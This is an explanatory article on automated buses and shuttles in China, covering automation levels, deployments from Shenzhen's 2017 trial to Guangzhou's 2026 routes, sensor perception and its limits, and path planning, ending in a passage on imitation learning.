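# Automated buses and shuttles in China: how perception, decision and action are validated for public transport

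## What automated buses are and where China runs them

An automated bus drives itself along a public transport route while an employee watches from on board or a control room. Those on Chinese streets are mostly small and electric. They share the road with cars, bicycles and pedestrians, and usually carry a safety officer, a trained person who can take the controls. Shenzhen first tried such buses on a public road in December 2017. In December 2026 Guangzhou was trying out larger buses, 8.5 metres long with standing room, on two regular city routes.

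Like a human driver, the software perceives the road, decides what to do, then acts through the steering and brakes. Engineers and regulators use fairly exact terms for what such a system can do and how it can fail, but newspapers and bus companies use the same terms more loosely.

### Levels, operating conditions and safety terms

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task while switched on. On a bus, it consists of the sensors, computers, driving software and electronic links to the steering, motor and brakes. Automatic braking for obstacles does not qualify on its own, because the driver still steers.

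The national standard GB/T 40429-2021 grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5, of which Levels 3 and 4 matter here. At Level 3 the system drives, but a person must take over when the system requests it. If roadworks close the lane ahead, for example, a Level 3 bus alerts the person at the wheel, who must be ready to steer around the barriers. A Level 4 system must handle the closure without that person. If it finds no way past, it makes a minimal-risk stop, for instance by slowing to a halt short of the barriers with its hazard lights on. It may still request help, but it must remain safe even if nobody responds. The standard only classifies systems, and a separate, mandatory standard, GB 44721-2026, sets safety requirements.

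The grade describes what the driving system does, not who is on board, so a Level 4 bus with a safety officer in the front seat is still Level 4. Writers often confuse the two. *We Ride Robotics Robobus* (Jackson) takes Level 4 to mean that a bus needs no safety driver on board, which is a fair design aim but a misleading guide to Chinese practice. *Shenzhen introduces 1st driverless shuttle loop* (Li, 2025) is closer to the standard, describing a system that does all the driving within a defined area and brings the vehicle to a safe stop if necessary.

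Both grades apply only within the system's operating conditions, which are the roads, speeds, weather and traffic its engineers designed it for. A minibus might be limited to one mapped loop, in daylight, below 40 km/h and without heavy rain. If a downpour starts halfway round, a Level 4 system has to detect that the bus is outside its operating conditions and stop safely. Automated lines in China tend to run from about nine in the morning until five or six in the evening. These hours are consistent with cautious operating conditions, but they could equally be due to staff rosters.

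Functional safety is protection against harm from faults in hardware or software. If a brake computer fails as the bus nears a stop, a second one brings the bus to a halt. Safety of the intended functionality is protection against harm when nothing has broken but the system is not good enough for the situation. Buses in Tongxiang, Zhejiang province, for example, used to rely on cameras and radar to read traffic lights, and recognition could suffer when a lorry blocked the view, when the sun was behind the signal, and in rain or fog (艾 and 费, 2026, *乌镇峰会黑科技！桐乡自动驾驶“宝宝巴士”升级亮相*). A spare computer would not have helped, because it would have worked from the same poor image. The city now sends signal states and countdowns from more than 500 junctions directly to the buses.

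A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Its top claim might be that a given minibus can serve the stop outside a metro station without injuring anyone on board or at the kerb. Narrower claims would support it, such as that the bus detects people stepping off the pavement, brakes gently enough for its passengers, and still stops when a computer fails. Each claim needs its own test results. The total distance driven can be part of the evidence, but somebody still has to argue which claims it supports.

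### One bus approaching a stop

An automated minibus is travelling at 30 km/h towards a stop where people are waiting, and a cyclist is riding along the kerb ahead of it. In the perception stage, cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) scan the surroundings, and software locates the bus on its map and identifies the cyclist, the waiting passengers and the kerb. WeRide, the company behind the buses on Shenzhen's route B888, says their sensors have a range of up to 200 metres (Awan, 2025, *Shenzhen's first level 4 driverless bus line launches with WeRide*), which is 24 seconds of travel at 30 km/h. In the decision stage, the software predicts what everyone nearby will do over the next few seconds. The cyclist may carry on past the stop or swerve around someone standing in the gutter, so the software plans a path that stays behind the cyclist instead of overtaking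 and cutting in. WeRide's buses switch to a kerbside mode before they reach the stop and keep correcting as they pull in. The action stage turns the planned path into commands for steering, motor and brakes. Slowing to a stop from 30 km/h at a steady 1 m/s² takes about eight seconds and 35 metres, so the bus has to start braking well before the shelter to stop gently. The cycle repeats many times a second, so if a child steps off the kerb, the next pass produces a new plan. An error in one stage affects the stages after it. If perception misses the cyclist, for example, the decision stage plans as though the kerb were clear.

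### How a bus differs from a robotaxi

Most public discussion of automated driving concerns robotaxis, which are ordinary-sized cars that passengers hail with a phone. Automated buses use the same kind of technology, but their task is harder in some respects and easier in others.

The biggest difference between automated buses and robotaxis is that bus passengers may be standing. *APEC倒计时，智慧交通铺就深圳“迎宾大道”* (钟, 马 and 叶, 2026), an October 2026 article on China National Radio's website, describes rides in both kinds of vehicle. In the robotaxi, the reporter fastened a seat belt before the car moved off. Guangzhou's new 8.5-metre bus has 20 seats, and its operator has fitted poles and allows passengers to stand, according to 东方财富网's *上新！广州2条公交线路试运营中运量自动驾驶巴士* (2026). Hard braking is often a robotaxi's safest response to a sudden hazard. On a bus it can throw a standing passenger to the floor, so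 the system has to balance the risk to a person in the road against the risk to passengers. Braking for a false alarm may also break a bus passenger's wrist when it would only jolt someone in a robotaxi.

Size adds to this. A heavy vehicle needs more braking force, and its weight changes at every stop as people get on and off. A long one sweeps a wider path through a turn because its rear wheels cut inside the front ones, and its corners can swing over the kerb where passengers wait.

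A fixed route lets engineers map every metre and rehearse every junction. But a bus has to serve each stop on its timetable, even if a delivery van is parked there, whereas a robotaxi company can route its cars around an awkward junction or decline to pick up on a crowded street. Buses also stop often. Shenzhen's route B998 leaves its terminal, calls at five named places and returns, covering 5.44 kilometres in total, so the bus pulls in about every 900 metres. Each time, it crosses the space where cyclists ride and comes close to pedestrians.

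Some robotaxi companies both write the software and run the cars, but bus services usually split the two jobs. *The large scale application of autonomous driving*, from UITP, the international association of public transport operators, describes this split in Guangzhou, where the public transport group handles operations and technology firms develop the driving algorithms. The operator is a wholly owned subsidiary of the city's bus group, according to 蒋 (2026) in *从载人到载物，广州以监管创新激活无人驾驶装备产业*. A public body therefore answers to passengers for software that another company wrote and keeps updating. It knows the route and its riders far better than the supplier does, but knows much less about the software.

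The Yunba, a driverless "bus" in Chongqing's Bishan district, runs on its own elevated line, which is 15.4 kilometres long and has 15 stations, as CRI's *Chongqing* (2026) reported. It does not belong in this comparison because it shares its line with no cyclists or vans. Its record is useful to people who design automated metros, but it provides almost no evidence about perception or decision in mixed traffic.

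### From Futian to Guangzhou, 2017 to 2026

In December 2017 Shenzhen Bus Group, a state-owned operator, put four Alphabus vehicles on a short three-stop route in the Futian bonded zone, a customs district. Li, in *Shenzhen bus operator joins Baidu, Google in autonomous driving race* in the South China Morning Post, called it the country's first trial of self-driving buses on public roads. China still prohibited such tests, and this one was possible only because the buses had special number plates, according to Caixin Global's *Self-Driving Buses Take Public Road Test in Shenzhen*. A company representative told Caixin that the buses largely drove themselves, though drivers sometimes had to intervene. A local firm, Haylion Technologies, supplied the software, so the operator and the developer were separate companies from the start.

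Manufacturers were building automated shuttles in China before operators ran them on scheduled lines. By July 2018, the internet company Baidu and the bus maker King Long had built 100 Apolong shuttles, which had no steering wheel or pedals (Gray, *This Chinese tech giant's latest gadget is... a bus*, 2018). Guangzhou's Science City, a business district in Huangpu, opened its first scheduled automated line in February 2023 (WeRide, *Guangzhou Huangpu District Science City opens the first self-driving convenient bus line*, 2023). Beijing began free trial rides between a metro station, a park and three cultural landmarks in March 2024 (Beijing Municipal Government, *Pilot Run of Driverless Shuttle Minibuses Between Three Cultural Landmarks*, 2024).

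In Shenzhen, small trials followed in Pingshan district in 2020 and in Nanshan district in 2023. Shenzhen Bus Group then planned a larger service for 2024, with 20 six-metre, nine-seat minibuses in Qianhai, a new business district, according to 齐 (2024) in *渐行渐近 自动驾驶产业驶入“快车道”*. The company likened the software's judgement to that of an experienced driver and said it could handle left turns across oncoming traffic at junctions without signals, crossings full of pedestrians, roadworks and vehicles blocking the lane. This is the supplier's and operator's description of their own product, and it gives no success rate. The first line, B998, opened on 26 August 2024 with five of the buses, according to Shenzhen Daily's *City's first autonomous bus route opens in Qianhai* (2024). Passengers had to be at least 18 and in good health, so the line's early experience did not include the schoolchildren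 and frail pensioners who ride ordinary city buses.

Route B888 followed a year later, on 26 August 2025, in much denser traffic. It runs across the old city centre between the Luohu crossing on the Hong Kong border and a shopping mall. The round trip covers 10.9 kilometres in about 65 minutes, according to The Standard's *Shenzhen launches free self driving bus route for cross border travelers*. That is roughly 10 km/h, including stops and red lights. 钟 and colleagues found that the line had carried a little over 22,000 passengers by the end of October 2026. That is about 50 a day over 14 months, so B888 serves more as a showcase for visitors than as mass transport.

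Guangzhou has gone further towards ordinary service. According to UITP, the city's public transport group had 50 automated buses on 21 routes by the end of October 2025, and they had covered 2.35 million kilometres and carried 1.23 million passengers. That is about one boarding for every two kilometres driven, which still suggests small, lightly loaded vehicles. The 8.5-metre buses are an attempt to change this. Five began trial service on route B1 and five on route 383 in late October 2026, according to 严's *广州自动驾驶巴士上新！8.5米L4级自动驾驶巴士在公交B1、383线路试运营* (2026). Dispatchers mix them with conventional buses, passengers pay the normal fare of 2 yuan, and anyone may board. The trial was still running on 5 December, according to 广州广播电视台's *全球首款8.5米L4级自动驾驶巴士广州试运营* (2026).

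Elsewhere, automated buses generally run as small local services. Xinhua's *'달리는 기술' 넘어 '편리한 일상'으로...中, 자율주행 상용화 '본궤도'* (2026) mentions buses in Hangzhou and Guiyang. It also gives national totals for connected and automated vehicles in general, with more than 57,000 kilometres of road open for trials and 220 million kilometres of test driving. Guangzhou's bus mileage a year earlier equals about one per cent of that test-driving total.

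Many services still have only provisional legal status. In a draft of revised rules, *深圳市智能网联汽车道路测试与示范应用管理实施细则（修订征求意见稿）*, Shenzhen's transport bureau (深圳市交通运输局) distinguishes road testing, which checks automated functions on designated roads, from demonstration, which carries people or goods on those roads as a pilot. Shenzhen Bus Group's permission for Qianhai was granted for demonstration. Automated vehicles in Shenzhen were still limited to testing and demonstration when revised city regulations took effect in July 2026, according to an official of the city's industry association. The official was responding to social media posts that said driverless taxis could now go anywhere in the city, as 中国互联网联合辟谣平台's *深圳将全域开放无人驾驶？* (2026) reported.

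### Who rides on a "driverless" bus

Chinese and foreign reports call nearly all of these vehicles driverless or unmanned. The table compares the main road services on the points that matter for safety. A dash means the named sources give no figure.

| Service | Vehicles | Route | Speed | Staff on board | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Futian, Shenzhen, December 2017 | Four, smaller than an ordinary bus | 1.2 km, three stops | — | Driver at the wheel | Li; Shenzhen Daily |
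| B998, Qianhai, from August 2024 | Five at opening; 6 m, nine seats | 5.44 km | — | Safety officer | 齐; Shenzhen Daily |
| B888, Luohu, from August 2025 | Minibuses; length — | 6.6 km out, 4.3 km back | About 10 km/h on average | Safety officer in front | Awan; 钟 and colleagues |
| Tongxiang, November 2026 | Six minibuses; length — | Three shuttle lines | Top speed over 30% higher than in 2025 | Safety officer in the driver's seat | 艾 and 费 |
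| B1 and 383, Guangzhou, from October 2026 | Ten; 8.5 m, 20 seats and standing room | Two regular city routes | — | Safety officer | 东方财富网 |

Every one of them has somebody on board. B888 is the clearest case of a line whose label doesn't match how it runs. At its launch, Li described "fully driverless minibuses with no steering wheels" and did not mention staff. Fourteen months later, 钟 and colleagues rode the line and found a safety officer sitting at the front with both hands off the steering wheel. Either the operator has changed the vehicles or one of the descriptions is wrong, but the eyewitness account is the better guide to how the line runs now.

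Xiong'an, the new city south of Beijing, opened a sightseeing line in August 2026 with a bus that has no steering wheel but still carries a safety officer. The officer can take over at any time during the ride, which serves eight stops and lasts about 40 minutes, as 李 (2026) reported in *坐自动驾驶巴士，开启雄安观光之旅*. A six-passenger shuttle that ran in Shenzhen's Lianhua Hill Park in late 2024 comes closest to an exception. Shenzhen Daily's *Autonomous sightseeing bus offers free rides in Lianhua Hill Park* (2024) called it unmanned and explained its Level 4 label as operation without a human driver as backup, which leaves open whether an attendant rode along. The shuttle took eight minutes to cover 450 metres, or about 3.4 km/h, which is slower than most visitors could have walked.

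Local rules are one reason automated buses carry safety officers; Shenzhen's rules required one on B998. Operators still have a strong financial motive to remove them. According to UITP's account of Guangzhou, wages make up as much as 60 per cent of the cost of conventional services, and full automation should cut operating costs by about 60 per cent. Savings that large would require eliminating almost the entire wage bill and spending next to nothing on control rooms. For now, Guangzhou is retraining its bus drivers as safety officers, so each automated bus still has a paid staff member on board.

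## Perception: detecting the road, people and the bus's own position

The perception stage must list the objects around the bus, with the position and speed of each, and locate the bus on its map.

### From sensor signals to a list of objects

WeRide's Robobus, the model on Shenzhen's route B888, carries lidar, cameras, radar and ultrasonic sensors, and Jackson gives their specifications. Lidar measures distance by timing the echoes of its laser pulses. The Robobus's main lidars have 128 beams and can record 6.9 million points a second. These points give accurate distances and shapes but no colour, so the bus needs its 12 cameras to read traffic lights. Software has to infer distance from the cameras' flat images. One camera has a narrow view for distant signals, and two fisheye cameras cover the ground beside the bus.

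Radar measures closing speed directly, because movement shifts the frequency of the radio echo, but it shows an object's shape only coarsely. The Robobus's front radar reaches 250 metres straight ahead but only 20 metres across its widest field of view. A WeRide engineer told Jackson that the company makes little use of this radar and keeps it as a last resort in case the forward cameras and lidars all fail. Ultrasonic sensors time echoes of sound and work over a few metres, so they are suited to measuring the gap to a kerb.

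To combine these signals, the software first puts them on one clock and into one coordinate frame centred on the bus. At 40 km/h the bus moves more than half a metre in 50 milliseconds, so even a small timing error makes the same cyclist appear in different places in the camera and lidar data. The software then groups lidar points and image regions into objects, draws a box around each and labels it as a car, a bicycle or a pedestrian. Engineers can fuse the raw data before this step or the detections after it. WeRide does both, and uses the second method particularly for objects partly hidden by others.

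The last step is tracking, in which the software matches each new box with one from the previous scan and calculates speed from the change in position. Ordinary lidar gives only a position on the first scan, so the software has no reliable speed yet for someone who has just stepped out from behind a van. In *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Pan, Nenchev and colleagues (2026) simulated an emergency-braking monitor that scans ten times a second. They assumed that a suddenly appearing object would have a stable track only after three scans, or about 0.3 seconds. Until then, their monitor can brake on position alone. The Robobus has a similar shortcut. Its normal perception cycle takes 40 milliseconds, but when something sizeable appears very close, the software skips classification and can trigger a response within 10 milliseconds.

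### Locating the bus on its map

Satellite positioning gives a first estimate of where the bus is. With corrections from a ground station it can be accurate to a few centimetres, but tall buildings reflect the signals and tunnels block them. An inertial sensor, which measures acceleration and rotation, carries the estimate across short gaps, although its error grows with time. Map matching corrects this drift by comparing the current lidar scan with a stored three-dimensional map and finding the position at which walls, poles and kerbs line up best. A fixed route keeps the map small enough to store on the bus.

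WeRide at first relied on satellites alone, until its buses had to use the tunnel between the company's island base and mainland Guangzhou. The Robobus now scores its satellite and lidar position estimates separately and gives priority to the more reliable one. If both score badly, it follows lane markings with its cameras and continues at a cautious speed until a good estimate returns. By contrast, when the shuttle in *Autonomous Shuttle Operation for Vulnerable Populations* (2024) lost its corrected satellite signal, its estimated position could jump, and the system braked suddenly to avoid leaving its route, although nothing was in the road. Standing passengers feel the same jolt from this kind of positioning error as they do when a bus brakes for a falsely detected pedestrian.

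### What roadside sensors add

A sensor on a lamp post may have a clear view of a person hidden from the bus's own sensors by a wall or a parked lorry. This is one attraction of what Chinese policy calls vehicle-road-cloud integration, in which vehicles, road equipment and cloud platforms exchange data. Securities Times reported that SenseTime, which supplied the minibuses for Shenzhen's B998, said the line would support the city's pilot of this approach. That does not establish how much the buses depend on roadside data. Tongxiang's direct link between traffic lights and buses is a more specific use.

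*Empowering Autonomous Shuttles with Next-Generation Infrastructure* (2024) describes a trial that extended the idea to pedestrians. The developers fitted each of two bus stops at a trade fair with a ceiling-mounted 360-degree lidar. Each stop tracked people nearby and sent their positions by radio to an automated shuttle. A screen showed waiting passengers what the system had detected, so they could check that it had detected them.

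Roadside data introduces its own errors. If a message is 0.2 seconds old, a cyclist riding at 18 km/h is a metre from the reported position. The bus and the roadside unit must also have matching clocks and coordinates, and the radio link between them can fail. A route therefore needs a safe speed for stretches where the bus has only its own sensors, including those where a roadside unit has just stopped working.

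### How far ahead a bus must detect

The detection range a bus needs follows from its stopping distance. Suppose it travels at speed v, and a time t passes between an obstacle coming into view and the brakes taking hold. The bus covers vt in that time. It then slows at a constant rate a, which takes v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, so it covers another v²/2a. The total is

d = vt + v²/2a

At 40 km/h, or 11.1 m/s, a bus with a delay of 0.5 seconds travels 5.6 metres before it starts braking. Braking at 2 m/s² adds 30.9 metres, for a total of about 36. Braking at 5 m/s² adds only 12.3 metres, for a total of about 18, but would be hard on standing passengers. Speed matters most because braking distance depends on its square. The table applies the same half-second delay to the top speeds of three Chinese buses.

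| Bus and top speed | Distance at 2 m/s² | Distance at 5 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| First Robobus, 15 km/h | 6 m | 4 m |
| Alphabus, 30 km/h | 22 m | 11 m |
| Current Robobus, 40 km/h | 36 m | 18 m |

The Alphabus speed is the upper end of the design range given in Xinhua's *Self-driving buses begin trial operation in Shenzhen* (2017). China Daily (2017) lists lasers, infrared, radar and a visual scanning system among the bus's safety features, but accounts of the bus don't give the sensors' ranges. The 22 metres is therefore the range the sensors needed, rather than a reported measurement. WeRide's first Robobus had two 16-beam lidars and a software limit of 15 km/h. The company added four lidars and 12 cameras before raising the limit to 40 km/h. The higher limit increased the distance needed to stop with gentle braking almost sixfold.

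The current Robobus's published lidar range of 200 metres is the distance at which a dark surface still returns an echo. That is more than five times the range the bus needs, but it overstates the margin because recognising a person takes more than one echo. The main lidar spreads its 128 beams over 40 degrees vertically. If they were evenly spaced, about eight or nine would hit an adult 36 metres away, and only one or two would hit an adult at 200 metres. The half-second delay also leaves little spare time. Pan and colleagues allowed 0.2 seconds before their simulated brakes began to respond and another 0.15 seconds for the force to build up. Waiting for a stable track would use up the rest. Their stopping formula is the one above with a fixed safety margin added.

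### Missed, false and misplaced objects

A missed detection is a real object that is not on the list. A false detection is an entry for something that is not there or is harmless, such as a cloud of steam listed as an obstacle. A tracking error is an object listed with the wrong position, speed or identity. For example, if the software swaps the identities of two cyclists who pass each other, it may calculate that one of them has turned round.

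Engineers usually measure detection with recall, the share of real objects the system finds, and precision, the share of its detections that are real. Tuning a detector to improve one tends to worsen the other. The detector gives each possible object a confidence score, and the software keeps those above a threshold. Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Characteristics Distance*, followed a car with a camera and found scores of at least 0.90 at close range, but beyond 70 metres the scores fluctuated and fell as low as 0.24. With a threshold of 0.4, the software would lose the car intermittently, while lowering the threshold to 0.2 would keep the car but also let through more shadows and reflections that look slightly like cars.

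Waiting to confirm a detection before braking involves the same compromise. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) inserted phantom obstacles into highway driving scenarios, and the vehicle made an emergency stop in 41.8 per cent of runs. In nearly three quarters of those cases, the phantom lasted less than 0.3 seconds. Ignoring any obstacle detected for less than 0.3 seconds would have prevented most of the false stops, but a bus at 40 km/h would travel 3.3 metres closer to a real child before braking. Better sensors and training can reduce both errors, but once the sensors and training are settled, somebody has to choose the balance between false stops and late braking.

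Engineers can tolerate fewer false alarms in a bus than in a car, because bus passengers may be standing. In the same highway tests, deceleration peaked above 6.5 m/s² in 29.4 per cent of the false braking events, which is harder than the emergency case in the table. In real service, the lidar on the shuttle for vulnerable passengers sometimes detected steam as a solid object, and the shuttle braked hard. On some occasions it accelerated and braked repeatedly until the operator took over and drove through the steam.

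Errors in distance can be just as serious. In the highway study, making obstacles seem 20 per cent farther away than they were delayed braking by half a second on average. At 40 km/h, a bus travels 5.6 metres in half a second, which is the entire delay allowed in the stopping calculation. Making obstacles seem too close increased emergency braking by 46.2 per cent. No object was missing in either test, so a count of detections would not have revealed the errors.

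### Rain, darkness, glare and hidden pedestrians

Rain and fog reduce contrast in camera images and scatter lidar pulses, while radar is less affected but gives only coarse shapes (*ObsDriveBench*, 2026). Sensor fusion helps if one sensor still has a good view, but it also has to handle disagreement, for instance when radar detects an object that the cameras no longer detect.

Jiang and colleagues measured how far away a camera system could reliably detect a red car and a dummy pedestrian. They drove towards both on a test road in Virginia, under clear skies and in artificial rain, and ran five existing detection models on 1,231 images without retraining them. For each image, they multiplied the model's confidence by the overlap between its predicted box and the true one. The reliable distance is the farthest point at which this score has a sufficient chance of exceeding a chosen threshold.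 They then averaged this distance over many thresholds. The table gives the range across the five models, and its last column compares that range with the 18 metres a bus needs to stop from 40 km/h when braking at 5 m/s².

| Condition | Car | Pedestrian | Models reaching 18 m for the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 60–105 m | 14–27 m | 4 of 5 |
| Rainy daylight | 43–87 m | 8–35 m | 3 of 5 |
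| Rainy night | 4–37 m | 5–24 m | 1 of 5 |
| Rainy night, streetlights | 5–37 m | 3–14 m | 0 of 5 |

No model detected the pedestrian from an average of 36 metres in any condition, so none would have supported gentle braking from 40 km/h. These were general-purpose models using one camera, and a bus with lidar and purpose-trained software should do much better. Oddly, one model detected the pedestrian from farther away in daytime rain than in clear weather, and streetlights made pedestrian detection worse. These details may not hold elsewhere, because the test used one dummy on one road. The large gap between detection distances for cars and pedestrians is harder to dismiss, and it matters because a bus spends much of its day approaching people on foot.

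None of the four conditions included low sun. Glare can saturate part of a camera image, leaving no detail for software to recover. Tongxiang had this problem when the sun was behind its traffic lights, though the account of it gives no error rate. Lidar can still measure the distance to a signal post in such light, but it cannot detect whether the lamp is red.

The rain in an artificial rain test can differ from the nominal setting. Xia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall*, cite measurements at a German facility, where a setting of 50 mm an hour produced only about 31. In another laboratory, lidar returns from a target fell as the rain setting rose, then partly recovered at the highest setting, apparently because different nozzles had changed the drops. Xia and colleagues sampled 45 points in a rain area of 2.4 by 7.2 metres and found that rainfall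 varied from place to place under one setting. They propose describing each test by the rain along the vehicle's path and checking it against drop sizes and lidar returns from real rain. Without such measurements, passing a test at a setting of 50 mm an hour is weak evidence that a bus can cope with real rain of that intensity.

Difficult weather and lighting conditions can also occur together. *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather* (2026) describes a test set that adds fog, rain, falling snow, snow on the ground and low light to ordinary road photographs, one, two or three at a time. With two strengths of each condition, every photograph yields 102 altered versions. Nobody could arrange that many combinations on a track for every stop on a route, but edited images cannot reproduce water on a lens or a wet road under the tyres. Beijing's draft track-test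 standard for passenger cars, the Beijing Municipal Administration for Market Regulation's *Technical specification for closed test site of intelligent connected vehicle*, puts its methods for night and special weather in an informative appendix, so they are not mandatory. That part of the standard does not cover buses.

Operators can respond to poor visibility by slowing down. If rain cuts the reliable range from 36 metres to 18, the stopping formula gives a maximum speed of about 27 km/h for braking at 2 m/s². Xinhua's *How technology is taking on everyday challenges of urban transport* (2026) describes an 8.5-metre bus that the Chinese companies MOGOX and BYD unveiled in Singapore with a local partner in November 2026. The bus uses rain sensors to adjust its speed and can hand control back to the safety operator in torrential rain. The companies call it a Level 4 bus, so that handover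 cannot be its only safeguard. The report does not give the rainfall thresholds or detection distances needed to judge whether the bus slows down enough.

Slowing down is also the main protection against hitting people hidden behind parked vehicles. If a child steps out 10 metres ahead of a bus travelling at 40 km/h, braking at 5 m/s² cannot prevent a collision even with perfect perception, because the bus needs 18 metres to stop. At 20 km/h it needs about six. Pan and colleagues allowed for this in their simulated crossings, where a small target stayed invisible until it entered the vehicle's path. They first identified the collisions that would happen even if the vehicle braked at the earliest possible scan, and did not count those as avoidable. On a bus route, these unavoidable collisions are of most interest because they indicate where the speed limit is too high for the distance the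 bus can see.

### Close to the bus's sides

A roof sensor's field of view passes over the heads of people standing next to the bus. If a lidar sits 2.6 metres up and its lowest beam points 20 degrees downward, the beam passes above a one-metre-tall child standing within about 4.4 metres. Bus builders therefore add sensors lower down or at the corners. The Robobus has cameras on arms extending about 30 centimetres from each corner, and blind-spot lidars at the front left and rear right.

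Because of this different layout, software trained on cars is less accurate on buses. Tanaka, Tan and Yamashita (2025), in *Domain Adaptation for Different Sensor Configurations in 3D Object Detection*, collected about 21,000 lidar frames with a robotaxi layout and 13,000 with a bus layout, all in Japan. They scored detectors on mean average precision, which combines precision and recall across five types of object, with 100 as a perfect score. A detector trained only on taxi data scored 53.1 on the bus data, against 62.0 for one trained on bus data. Retraining the taxi detector with a tenth of the bus data raised its score to 61.8. The retraining needs little bus data, but an operator has to know that the supplier has done it, and a long record with robotaxis does not prove this.

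The wider path that a bus sweeps in a turn adds another difficulty. Pan and colleagues placed a cylinder 60 centimetres high at the outer edge of a simulated vehicle's path, on straight roads and on bends with radii from 6 to 26 metres. They compared three ways of defining the area that the monitor checks for obstacles. A simple slanted box eventually included the cylinder every time, but often too late, and 36.1 per cent of runs ended in a collision. A strip traced by the rear corners missed the cylinder altogether in 57.7 per cent of runs, mostly on bends of 16 metres or less. An area built from the sweep of all four corners produced no misses or collisions. The simulated vehicle was not a bus and the cylinder did not move, but the Robobus could take bends this tight, as it can turn within a radius of 5.5 metres.

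### Why an average score does not make a route safe

Tanaka and colleagues' best detector raised the overall score on bus data from 53.1 to 65.6, but its score for pedestrians fell from 65.0 to 62.6. Most of the gain came from recognising other buses, which matters less at a crowded stop than detecting pedestrians. The scoring rule they used also accepts several distance tolerances, the loosest of which is four metres. A detection that places a cyclist three metres from her true position can therefore earn part of the score, although an error that large could lead to a collision.

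Average precision also doesn't show how far away a model can reliably detect objects. On the rainy night, Jiang and colleagues found that the model with the best average precision for the car had a reliable range of only 22 metres, while another with a slightly lower score reached 37 metres. The second is the better choice for stopping a bus. Recall, similarly, doesn't show when misses occur. Suppose a system running at ten frames a second misses a pedestrian in 10 of 200 consecutive frames. Its recall is 95 per cent whether the misses are scattered or consecutive. Tracking can bridge scattered misses, but ten in a row leave the pedestrian undetected for a full second, in which a bus at 40 km/h travels 11 metres.

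A public dataset also has its own mix of streets, whereas a bus route has particular features, such as a shelter with reflective glass, a hedge or a junction that faces the evening sun. The same bus passes them dozens of times a day, so a weakness that barely affects the dataset average can recur on every trip. The figures WeRide gave Jackson, a range of 200 metres and an outline error of under 5 centimetres, describe how well the system measures objects it has found, but how often it misses them matters more to passengers and pedestrians on B888. A more useful test would record, for each stop and junction, the distance at which the bus first detects and keeps track of a child, an adult and a cyclist, by day, at night and in rain. Engineers could then compare the shortest distance at each place with the bus's stopping distance at its actual speed there.

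## Decision: predicting traffic and learning from human drivers

The decision stage turns the list of objects from perception into a path and a speed for the next few seconds. Suppose a six-metre minibus is standing at a kerbside stop with its doors closed, and the software has to decide when to pull out to the left. A cyclist 10 metres behind the rear bumper is riding at 18 km/h and will pass on the left. A car 60 metres behind the bumper is travelling at 40 km/h in the lane the bus has to enter.

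### Predicting what the cyclist and the car will do

The simplest prediction is that everyone keeps the same speed and direction. The cyclist would then draw level with the front of the bus after about three seconds and be four metres ahead of it after four. The car would pass the front after six. This method is often accurate enough for a second or two, but people react to buses. The car's driver may notice the indicator and slow down to let the bus out, and the cyclist may swing wide.

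Developers train prediction networks on recorded traffic. For each road user, such a network produces several possible paths and a probability for each, such as a 30 per cent chance that a car will slow. Testers need to check these probabilities as well as the paths. Of all the cars given a 30 per cent chance of slowing, about 30 per cent should slow.

The bus's own movement also affects whether other drivers slow down, since a driver who would not slow for a stationary bus may do so once the bus begins to edge out. In *Unfreezing the Robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) showed that when a planner does not account for how people respond to the robot, its uncertainty about their positions grows until every path looks dangerous, and the robot stops or makes a needless detour. They proposed predicting the movements of the robot and the people together, on the assumption that they make room for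 one another. Without a similar assumption, a bus could wait a very long time to leave a busy stop, but a bus that assumes too much cooperation will pull out in front of drivers who do not intend to slow.

### Choosing when to leave

The planner then generates candidate paths, each with its own timing, and checks them against the predictions. The table shows four cases, assuming that the bus accelerates at 1 m/s² and blocks the lane as soon as it starts, and that the car's driver takes a second to react.

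| Departure | Cyclist | Car | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | Bus cuts across the cyclist's path | Hardly has to brake | Rejected |
| After 4 s, car has kept its speed | 4 m ahead of the bus | Has to brake at about 9 m/s² | Rejected |
| After 4 s, car has been slowing at 1.5 m/s² | 4 m ahead of the bus | 28 m behind at 18 km/h, no need to brake | Allowed |
| After 7 s, car has kept its speed | Well ahead | Has passed | Allowed |

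The rejected departures break a constraint, which is a limit that no candidate may cross, such as a minimum gap to a cyclist or a maximum for the braking that the bus forces on others. The planner ranks the remaining candidates by cost:

cost = w₁ × delay + w₂ × discomfort + w₃ × risk

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each item matters, and the planner takes the candidate with the lowest total. If forcing the car to brake were a cost rather than a constraint, a supplier could raise the weight on delay to keep a late bus on schedule, and a high enough weight would make the planner choose the dangerous four-second departure. An operator should therefore ask for the list of constraints as well as the weights.

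The planner runs about ten times a second, so it can put off choosing a departure time while it waits for the cyclist and watches the car. After four seconds it has measured whether the car is slowing and no longer has to predict this. The planner has fewer options once the bus starts to pull out, because stopping again may leave the bus across the lane.

*Baidu Apollo EM Motion Planner* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) describes a planner of this type that Baidu had used for about 68,000 kilometres of driving by May 2018. It calculates a path, then a speed along that path, and repeats the two steps to improve both. To choose the speed, it plots distance along the path against time. Each road user who will cross the path fills a patch of this graph, and the speed curve must pass above the patch for the vehicle to go first or below it for the vehicle to go second. At the bus stop, the cyclist's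 patch ends after about four seconds. If the car keeps its speed, its patch begins so soon afterwards that no gentle curve fits between the two.

### Two meanings of driving like a human

Suppliers who say their software drives like a person may mean that it perceives, decides and acts in sequence, as a driver does, or that it uses imitation learning, which trains a model to reproduce what human drivers did in recorded situations. The planner above follows the same sequence without any record of human driving, because engineers wrote its constraints and chose its weights. Shenzhen Bus Group's comparison of its software's judgement to an experienced driver's could mean either, though the two designs fail in different ways.

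For imitation learning, engineers collect N recorded moments. Each consists of a situation sᵢ, such as the positions and speeds of the bus, cyclist and car, and the driver's action aᵢ, such as waiting or steering out. The model π has adjustable numbers θ, and training looks for the values that make its actions match the driver's most closely:

θ* = argmin over θ of (1/N) Σ ℓ(π_θ(sᵢ), aᵢ)

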